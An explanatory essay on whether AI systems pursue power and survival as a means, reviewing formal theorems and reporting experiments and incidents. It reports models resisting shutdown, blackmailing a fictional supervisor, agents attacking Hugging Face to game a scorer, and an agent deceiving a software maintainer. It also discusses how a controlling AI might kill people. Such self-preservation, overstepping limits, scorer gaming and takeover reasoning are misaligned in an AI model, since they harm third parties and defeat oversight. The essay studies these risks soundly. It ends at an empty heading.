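Suppose a trained agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or carry on. In this version, it collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to certain other states repeatedly. If shutdown is the best choice under some training-compatible goal, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent could keep revisiting. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those states creates a new goal under which the agent does better to carry on, because it can collect the high reward many times. The new goal still fits the training record, since the agent never visited either state in training.

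With $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour carrying on, and different swaps never produce the same counterpart. So at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is three quarters if $n$ is 3, and 99 in 100 if $n$ is 99.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the goals compatible with its training, there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, the agent is patient, and the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. The assumption that no reward is negative excludes agents that would rather stop because every further step lowers their total reward.

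The result depends mainly on the assumptions about randomness and novelty. If the agent has never been shut down in training and can't reach anything familiar, its training doesn't constrain how it ranks its choices. The theorem wouldn't apply if developers regularly shut the agent down in training and rewarded it for complying. The agent might still resist, but the count couldn't be used to estimate how likely that was. The CoinRun result also fits badly with a random draw of goals. The agent learned the wrong goal, but it was one of the two obvious readings of its training, not an arbitrary place on the map.

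### Thorstad's objections

*What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of Thorstad's 2026 paper, argues that these results do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. The 2026 version makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues.

**The theorems concern shutdown rather than disempowerment.** The argument for catastrophe requires that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance matters mostly at a later stage. If an AI were already trying to disempower people, its resistance to shutdown would explain why they couldn't switch it off. But resisting shutdown doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower people in the first place. Even an AI whose goal is to save the whales can put itself in a better position to achieve that goal.

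The objection succeeds despite a sensible reply, which is that people control the off switch, so an agent that wants to stay on has a reason to control people. That argument isn't part of the theorem, and the agent might do just as well by hiding a copy of itself or by being too useful to switch off. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower other agents.

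Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. In each state the agent does something like counting sheep. It can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the second theorem entering it is the better choice under most permutations.

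In the hallway, this means replacing the shutdown door with 97 doors to separate dream rooms and keeping the three ordinary rooms. A random agent now picks a dream room 97 times in 100. If we trust this count, we have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. We might instead reject it because a sensible agent would see the 97 dream rooms as much the same, but then we have no reason to trust the earlier count, which implied that most agents would avoid shutdown.

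One reply to the second half of this dilemma is that the outside world contains many outcomes that differ in ways an agent might plausibly care about, such as how many theorems it proves, while the dream rooms don't. Shutdown would then be unattractive because so few goals can be achieved there, however finely we divide it. This seems right, and it is also the old informal argument that a robot can't fetch coffee when it is dead. But it relies on a judgement about which goals are plausible, a judgement the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary. Because of Dreamland, the count can't be used as a forecast, though the informal argument is about as strong as it was before.

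**An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them.** Most permutations of a shutdown-preferring agent's values would make it resist shutdown, but Thorstad argues that this doesn't show the agent was lucky to turn out as it did. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he couldn't easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most permutations criminal without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

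This is clearly right about a particular agent whose values we know, but it is less decisive when we don't know them. Thorstad can be confident about the old lady because we know a lot about how people with normal upbringings turn out, and nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligent systems. Krakovna and Kramar offer the natural reply that training may leave many goals open and we can't tell which one the agent has learned. Even so, not knowing the goal is a poor reason to treat all the goals compatible with training as equally likely. A useful forecast would need evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

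### Random desires without the board game

To reach his result about preserving desires, Gallow imagines a superintelligence named Sia and draws her desires at random. Each possible world gets a number for how much she wants it. The numbers are drawn independently, with the same average for every world and a symmetric spread around that average. Gallow doubts that real AI systems would get their desires this way, but he grants it for the sake of argument and asks which choices would be rational for Sia.

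In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is staying on and the other is shutting down. The same was true in the hallway, where shutdown was as likely to beat any single room as to lose to it. A bias can appear only when there are more options or when one choice leads to others.

Gallow finds three biases:

- *Towards acts that leave less to chance.* The value of an act with one certain outcome is a single random draw, which may be very high or very low. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many draws, so it tends to be middling, and a middling value seldom wins when there are several competitors. Gallow proves this for desires that follow a bell curve.
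- *Towards keeping her desires.* Suppose Sia can keep her desires and later choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose $a$. Keeping them gives her the better of two draws, while changing them gives her one. If the draws all come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.
- *Towards choices that allow more choices later.* Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. If there are 100 prizes and waiting costs nothing, she takes the first only if she wants it more than the other 99, which happens one time in a hundred.

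The last of these is essentially Turner and colleagues' result, derived in a different way. But Gallow finds no general bias towards the other four items on Bostrom's list: self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Sia might even be less inclined to make herself smarter, since she can't predict what she would choose afterwards.

His argument about survival uses Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so a random Sia will probably play. The example shows that wanting more options differs from wanting to survive. However, it treats a safe life as a single outcome with no further choices. If being alive meant having thousands of further choices, the same bias toward more choices would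 favour safety. As with Dreamland, whether the bias favours survival depends on how we divide up the outcomes.

The biases also don't clearly favor killing people. A world without humans might contain fewer choices, because other agents keep presenting you with decisions. A plan to exterminate humanity would depend on how people fought back, which leaves a lot to chance. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow considered an early action that opened up more choices but made the future less predictable. Two of the biases would then conflict, and he had "no idea" which would be stronger.

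Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Even if Sia were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, that wouldn't make extermination probable.

Gallow's assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent is hard to accept, because it means that two worlds differing by one grain of sand would get unrelated values. Almost any goal we can describe gives similar worlds similar values. His results are a good test of the claim that rationality alone makes agents dangerous, but weaker evidence about the agents anyone might build.

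### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He points out that Gallow and Thorstad mostly show that it lacks support, not that it is false. He also thinks the earlier theorems are too narrow. Turner's results assume that the agent adds up discounted rewards over time. In an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent allocates resources among regions of the world, with specific rules for how each region changes and how resources produce more resources. Results that depend on such details give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

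Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events intervene, and each path ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities for the outcomes are random. He proposes several definitions of power and concludes that each is, to some degree, a convergent instrumental goal.

He also proves that no notion of power that is convergent in this sense can rank every pair of options. Suppose an AI could gain control of either a country's army or its banks. Which would give it more power may depend on what it wants to do, and if so, we can't predict its choice just from knowing that it seeks power.

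The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so no other position could be better, whatever its goal, and the ranking problem disappears. An agent with only a chance of such power must still weigh the risk of failure against what it could get by cooperating with people, like the theorem prover in its data centre. The thesis therefore best predicts the behaviour of the agents that would be most dangerous if they sought power, provided that cooperation offers them much less than they could take.

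This reasoning works only if an outcome doesn't include how the agent reached it. Gallow objects that real agents can care about what they do, not only about the result. Sia might prefer to continue calculating pi rather than stop to conquer anyone. An AI that placed great value on never having seized power could not get what it wanted by seizing power, no matter how much control it gained.

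## Do present AI systems pursue power or survival as a means?

The theorems don't establish which goals training produces, so several groups have tested trained systems. They give a language model an ordinary task, add an obstacle, and watch for subgoals that nobody asked for, such as staying switched on. A positive result can have several causes. The model may pursue survival as a means to completing the task, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, or for its own sake. It may also have misread its instructions or treated the situation as a puzzle. These causes can look the same in a single run, so researchers have to change the set-up and run it again to tell them apart.

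### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known test of this kind comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can keep control of AI systems. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there asked leading models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. According to Thorstad's paper on the shutdown problem, they tested thirteen models, and the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

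Thorstad doesn't find this surprising. The researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to see shutdown as more than an interruption. He finds it more surprising that clearer instructions did not always work. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interfered with its task only lowered the figure to 67%. It fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

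*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports a reanalysis by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. In its version, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown halfway would prevent it from completing the task.

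| What the model was told | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a model as compliant only if it immediately fetched the next problem, so a model that tried to save its work first failed the test. The 7% in the top row therefore does not mean that the model sabotaged its shutdown 93% of the time. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

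The model's written reasoning helps to explain the failures. When Gemini didn't comply despite an advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The DeepMind team compares this to an escape room, where a player told that picking up the key will end the game may well assume that the puzzle is to get around that rule.

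The DeepMind team also tried the clarified instructions on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The team does not claim that its wording would work everywhere. Zero failures in 1,000 independent runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would matter for a system that people run millions of times. When the team tested Palisade's own clarified prompts, they worked less well than DeepMind's, so small changes in wording make a large difference.

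The two teams disagree less than this suggests, because Palisade also attributes the resistance to an effort to complete the task, not to a general will to survive. The version with the replacement is evidence against such a will, since a model that valued its own existence should have resisted most when it was about to be wiped. The version in which shutdown came after the task also fits the task-completion explanation, but instrumental convergence predicts the same result, because staying on no longer helps with anything once the answers are in. The reanalysis therefore weakens the case for survival as a final goal but not as a means, at least when the instructions don't say which of two goals comes first.

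Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's results are weak evidence about a catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm; it was one task in one study; most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4; and clearer instructions removed it. The point about Grok 4 holds only once the researchers had told the models to comply. Before that, o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly as often. His point about harm seems the most important. A model that ignores an unexplained interruption to a maths test might behave differently if it knew that carrying on would kill people, and the experiment didn't test this.

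### Blackmail in a fictional company

In one experiment in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to a set of fictional emails. Claude could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The model could still have been protecting its task, so Anthropic compared runs with and without a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. In the runs without a conflict, the model read in emails that its replacement would pursue exactly the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from Anthropic's account quoted in a comment on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*.

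The task alone doesn't easily explain that result. Bostrom argued that an agent has little reason to preserve itself if something else can carry on its work, and here a new system was about to do so. In their written reasoning, some models distrusted the claim that the new system had the same priorities. If they were right, survival was still a means to their goal. Others reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Some invented rules that permitted self-preservation, or simply stated that it was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a real desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the set-up.

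Clear instructions also helped less here than in the maths test. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post that favours the ambiguity explanation, reports that the models still blackmailed people when Anthropic put explicit safety warnings in the prompts. In some scenarios they let a fictional person die by failing to act. Nobody had told Claude to threaten anyone, so ambiguity explains the blackmail less well than it explains why a model finishes a maths test it was told to finish. The post's title therefore seems too strong for the blackmail results.

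The experiment doesn't show whether the models treated the threat as real. The inbox contained a deadline, a secret and little else, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may have continued the scenario the way such a story usually goes. The same behaviour could still do harm if the model later had access to a real inbox. But it is hard to infer a lasting motive from what the models did here, because they might act differently in another scenario.

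### Scoring models for instrumental goals

Each of these experiments tests one or two subgoals in one setting. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks, covers more subgoals, with six groups of tasks based on the classic lists of convergent drives. Another language model scores each response from 0 to 1 for how strongly it shows the subgoal. The tested model's "Instrumental Rate" is the share of its responses that score above 0.5.

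*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies this benchmark to checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-3, an openly published language model. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right, as in maths or coding.

In the discussion of the DeepMind reanalysis, one critic expected instrumental reasoning to get stronger as developers train models by reinforcement learning on longer tasks. Comparing checkpoints of one model is a good way to test this, because they differ mainly in how much training they have had. Comparing a Claude model with a Gemini model can't test it, because the two differ in many other ways.

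A judge model classifies responses as power-seeking or not, so the paper also measures how often two judges agree. Even if they always agreed, the rate would only describe how a model responds to 76 prompts written to bring out these subgoals. It doesn't estimate how often the model would pursue them in ordinary work, or show whether a response came from a stable preference, the wording of the task, or an attempt to give the kind of answer the prompt seemed to call for.

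### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in which tests spilled over into the real world provide more evidence about the models of 2026 than these staged scenarios do. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent was a single run of a language model that could take actions on a computer, and it had to break into a test program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

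OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to tasks that could not be solved. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given such tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

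METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. In their written reasoning, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, 89 hoped for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 were interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. Many agents had several of these motives, but for about 60, understanding the scorer appeared to be the main one.

This is a clear example of an assigned task leading to subgoals that nobody asked for. The agents' task was to pass a test. They thought they had to fool the scorer to pass, and they expected to find the information they needed for that on another company's servers, which they could only reach with more access. The plan was based on a mistake. The agents had worked out the answers that the test required, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong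 way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

Ambiguous instructions do not explain this case well. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One explained its decision as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. The agents may still have been confused about authority, since they received assignments from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

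More surprisingly, some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to crash their own run or make them fail their task, because the results would help the other agents. One that had a large budget left, but believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another dropped a risky experiment after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its run in more than 20%. The agents protected their runs only while the runs still seemed useful, which is how an agent behaves if it values survival just as a means.

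Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* suggests extending the concern to "peer-preservation", in which models protect other models from shutdown. Its examples include inflating another model's scores and copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to somewhere safe. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did a lot for their peers, but often they weren't trying to preserve them. Some recruited agents that were near the end of their budgets and pressed them to sacrifice what was left of their runs. A shared interest in fooling the scorer explains this better than loyalty does, though METR did find some agents helping others with no clear benefit to their own task.

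These are all apparent motives. The researchers had six days to go through over a thousand very long records, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. METR warns that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the team did not have time to check its classification of the 100 agents in detail. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that read the records. The other 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", so the rates may not carry over to models that the public can use.

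### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

A smaller incident came to light in the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

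In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That figure probably overstates how often separate agents would think of this on their own, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and materials it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

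According to AISI, the agent did these things to complete its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, and it turned to deception after other approaches had failed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, much like the impossible tasks in the OpenAI test. But in others, the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", like a genie granting a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

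### A standing drive or a fresh calculation each time?

In the discussion of their post, the DeepMind side distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. They thought the maths test was evidence only of the narrow kind, which they found much less frightening. If people can set a model's goal in each session, they can also add a rule that outranks that goal, such as never doing anything the model's creators would disapprove of if they were fully informed.

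The critic who expected longer training to strengthen instrumental reasoning replied that the thesis had only ever required the narrow kind. A system could start each session with a new goal and no memory of the last one, work out again that resources and survival would help, and seek them. People would face much the same danger even though the system had no lasting drive for anyone to discover.

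He is right about the thesis, which applies equally to a goal someone has just typed in. But whether the danger is the same depends on whether a rule typed in alongside the goal would hold. In the maths test it held completely once the wording was right, but in the Hugging Face attack the agents knew the limits of their task and went beyond them. Those limits described how to pass the test but did not specify that staying within them mattered more than passing, so a stronger rule might have worked better. Neither side of the discussion expected a general reminder to obey the user's intent to be enough. The DeepMind side explained that the model doesn't know what the user intends in such a strange situation.

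The incidents show little sign of a stable drive for power. The agents looked for access that seemed useful for a particular score, and the one that coordinated much of the cheating appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to its task. To show that such a drive exists, researchers would have to find the same behaviour across unrelated tasks and trace it to training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outside researchers would need access to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for earlier incidents, and ideally remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed.

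Present AI systems show even less sign of wanting to harm people. Russell told the news agency AFP, in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, that fears of extinction are not about current AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes showed restraint. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, another avoided deleting or restarting the company's servers, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. METR found that such concerns only rarely changed what the agents did, which suggests that the agents gave other people's interests some weight, but usually less than they gave a test score. The investigation did not establish how they would have weighed a human life, because its agreed scope excluded whether they would have done anything more harmful.

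## Would an AI in control have a reason to kill people?

Suppose an AI controls the world and doesn't value human life for its own sake. It doesn't hate people, and its final goal is unrelated to them, such as proving theorems. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that this AI would still kill everyone.

### Matter, rivals and side effects

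People and other living things contain matter and energy that the AI could use. Soares quotes his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares argues that the AI would harvest the living world as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. The Sun and the asteroids contain vastly more matter and energy, but the AI could harvest them as well.

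He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy that area receives from sunlight in a day. Even if every square metre of the planet held that much, burning all of it would release less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. So an AI that can already collect the Sun's light would gain some energy by burning the biosphere, but extremely little.

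People could also cause trouble by building another superintelligence, which could be a serious rival even if people themselves were not. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to catch every attempt. One commenter on his essay disagrees, arguing that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each human, and that running them would not take much energy compared with what a human body uses. That seems right once the AI's control is secure, but it's less convincing for the early period, when the AI might have few machines to spare.

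Finally, an AI could kill people without making any decision about them, if its factories, mines and power stations expanded fast enough to make Earth uninhabitable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares in the comments on the essay, finds this more important and more plausible than an AI blocking out the Sun.

### The cost of leaving some sunlight

An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy might build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. Earth would then freeze, unless the AI left a gap for it. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc of radius $R$ (about 6,400 km) at a distance $D$ (about 150 million km). At that distance the sunlight has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi D^2$, so Earth intercepts

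$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi D^2} = \frac{R^2}{4D^2} \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

of it, or about one part in two billion.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because it is a tiny part of his fortune; he would have to want to. Similarly, the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to let sunlight through to Earth, and an AI that places no value on anything living here will take that light too.

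This argument is right about a wholly indifferent AI, but the same arithmetic shows that very little concern for humans would be enough for an AI to spare them. If it valued human survival as much as a millionth of the Sun's output, it would leave the gap, because the energy lost through it would be about two thousand times less than that.

Keeping people alive could cost less still. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together need about 800 gigawatts, a very small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. (Growing the food would take a good deal more energy than the food contains, so this is a minimum.)

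The argument also assumes that the AI will always have a use for more energy. Yudkowsky grants that some AI might be content with less, but he doesn't expect developers to stop after building one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

### The heat from an expanding industry

Human energy use runs at about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. That heat is negligible today, but it would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight if energy use grew to 12,000 terawatts, which is 600 times the present level. Since

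$$\log_2 600 \approx 9.2,$$

this takes only about nine doublings.

We can estimate the warming from the fact that a planet in balance gives off as much heat as it takes in. The heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, and Earth radiates to space roughly as a body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C) would. Ten percent more heat therefore raises its temperature by

$$255 \times \left(1.1^{1/4} - 1\right) \approx 6\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

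This leaves out feedbacks that would add to the warming, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. After about 12.5 doublings, industrial heat would match the absorbed sunlight, and the same formula gives a rise of nearly 50 °C. People might then survive only in artificial shelters, if something maintained the shelters for them.

At a growth rate of 2% a year, energy use doubles about every 35 years, so nine doublings take more than three centuries. An industry of robots that build more robots might grow much faster. If it doubled every year, it would reach the same point in nine years.

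The calculation assumes that the energy comes from a source other than the sunlight that already reaches Earth, such as fusion or solar collectors in space that beam power down. Solar panels on the ground mostly divert sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway. An AI could also avoid the problem by building its industry in space.

The economist Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), recommends speeding up the development of space because an AI industry there would compete less with humans for scarce resources. Space is hostile to people but much less so to robots and computers. Smith also observes that as societies get richer, their consumption of goods levels off and they place less of a burden on nature. That is weak evidence about AI, because people eventually own enough things, while an AI with an open-ended goal might never have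 enough. Moving to space helps more, but the mines and factories are on Earth, so the expansion would start here, and an AI in a hurry could ruin the planet before it left.

### How much would an AI gain by killing everyone?

Christiano complained that Soares had not put numbers on his argument. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. Most of the matter the AI could ever reach lies in distant galaxies and would take billions of years to collect. A month is roughly a hundred-billionth of ten billion years, so a month's delay would make the AI lose very little of the total.

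When the gain is this small, even a faint preference for keeping people alive can outweigh it. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and notes that people would spend far more than that on many goals, including the treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

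But Christiano also thinks a faint preference could lead an AI to kill people. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or not like humans very much. He considers it about as likely as not that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

Soares answered that his essay was only about an AI that is *utterly* indifferent, and that its argument was never enough on its own to show that everyone will die. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. Such an AI might build an improved imitation of humanity and get rid of the original, which he counts as killing us.

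Soares and Christiano disagree less about indifference than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, mostly sides with Christiano. But in Redwood's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he accepts Soares's starting point. He expects that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive of any kind to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. So human survival depends on whether the AI would have such a motive. It might find people useful, care about them slightly, or expect somebody else to reward it for sparing them.

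### Trade and the ants

People who hope a powerful AI would trade with humanity often hear that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, finds that ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops and carrying glue into small cracks. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, worth around $3, so $5 a day might be enough to hire it. For that money it could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

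According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so they won't have that problem. Even an unskilled creature that can communicate has something to offer, because it can agree to move out of the way. If we could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving, both sides would gain.

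Grace admits that AI may eventually be able to do everything people do. Starting from that point, Soares argues that once an AI can rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment, it gains more by taking the person apart than by trading with them. People still keep cows because nobody can yet turn the parts of a cow into something more useful than a cow, whereas the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car.

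Some people reply with the economic law of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two invented countries:

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, without trade | 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

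With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

But the law compares trading only with working alone, not with taking Sylvania's land and putting something more productive on it. Trade would protect people from an AI that could do this only if their work were worth more to the AI than any other use it could make of the food, space and sunlight they use. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if this were true.

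Grace's argument is convincing about an AI that still depends on people to run power stations and repair its hardware. Such an AI has a reason to keep at least the useful people alive, and it can easily tell them what it wants. The reason lasts only until machines can do the same jobs for less. (Deals that people and AI systems make before either side has won are another matter, because people then still have power to bargain with.)

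### Would slight concern be enough?

Soares points out that plenty of horses are still alive because some people enjoy having them around. If an AI felt that way about humans, it wouldn't kill them. But he believes that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely.

He and Yudkowsky develop this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. Two of their central points, from the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* page, are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

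Another page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, considers an AI that has picked up millions of preferences from its training data. One of them is for "free people getting what they want", and the AI spends a billionth of the universe on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would probably still turn out badly, because caring about humans in the right way is "a small, narrow target". The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish to destroy humanity. It might count all animals as people, with nearly equal weight, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might edit humans to suit its other preferences, just as people who love nature might still want to get rid of its cruellest parasites.

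Most of their examples, though, leave somebody alive, even if most people would consider the futures terrible. In one, the AI holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. In another, it separates people so that they can't kill each other. The examples strongly support the claim that slight concern seldom leads to a *good* future, but give much weaker support to the claim that it seldom prevents human death. Yudkowsky and Soares do add that they think even a small population of happy humans in a terrarium is unlikely, because AIs will probably be so strange.

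In a related exchange with Soares, Christiano objected that it isn't so hard to help people without doing something they consider as bad as murder, since a helper can ask them. He also argued that humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures, so he found it strange to be confident that AI systems would spend a million times less. Soares doubted that humans are kind in the relevant sense. He thought that if people met a young alien species, they would try to teach it their own values instead of giving it what it wanted. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting that an AI would keep people and warp them into something it preferred.

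Humans are only one species, which is very little evidence, and their record is mixed. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never act well on extremely small priorities, even those that need few resources, because each takes some attention. An AI might therefore care slightly about people but never act to save them. He considers this unlikely, since an AI that manages a huge industrial expansion might handle small tasks better than we do.

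Soares is pessimistic mainly about training. If developers could reliably give an AI any goal they chose, they could include a modest weight on keeping people alive, which the arithmetic above suggests would do much to protect them. A successfully trained AI would be wholly indifferent to people only if its developers left people out of its goal. They might do so by oversight, or because they expected the AI to stay under human control and never have to decide whether to spare people.

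### Payment from outside

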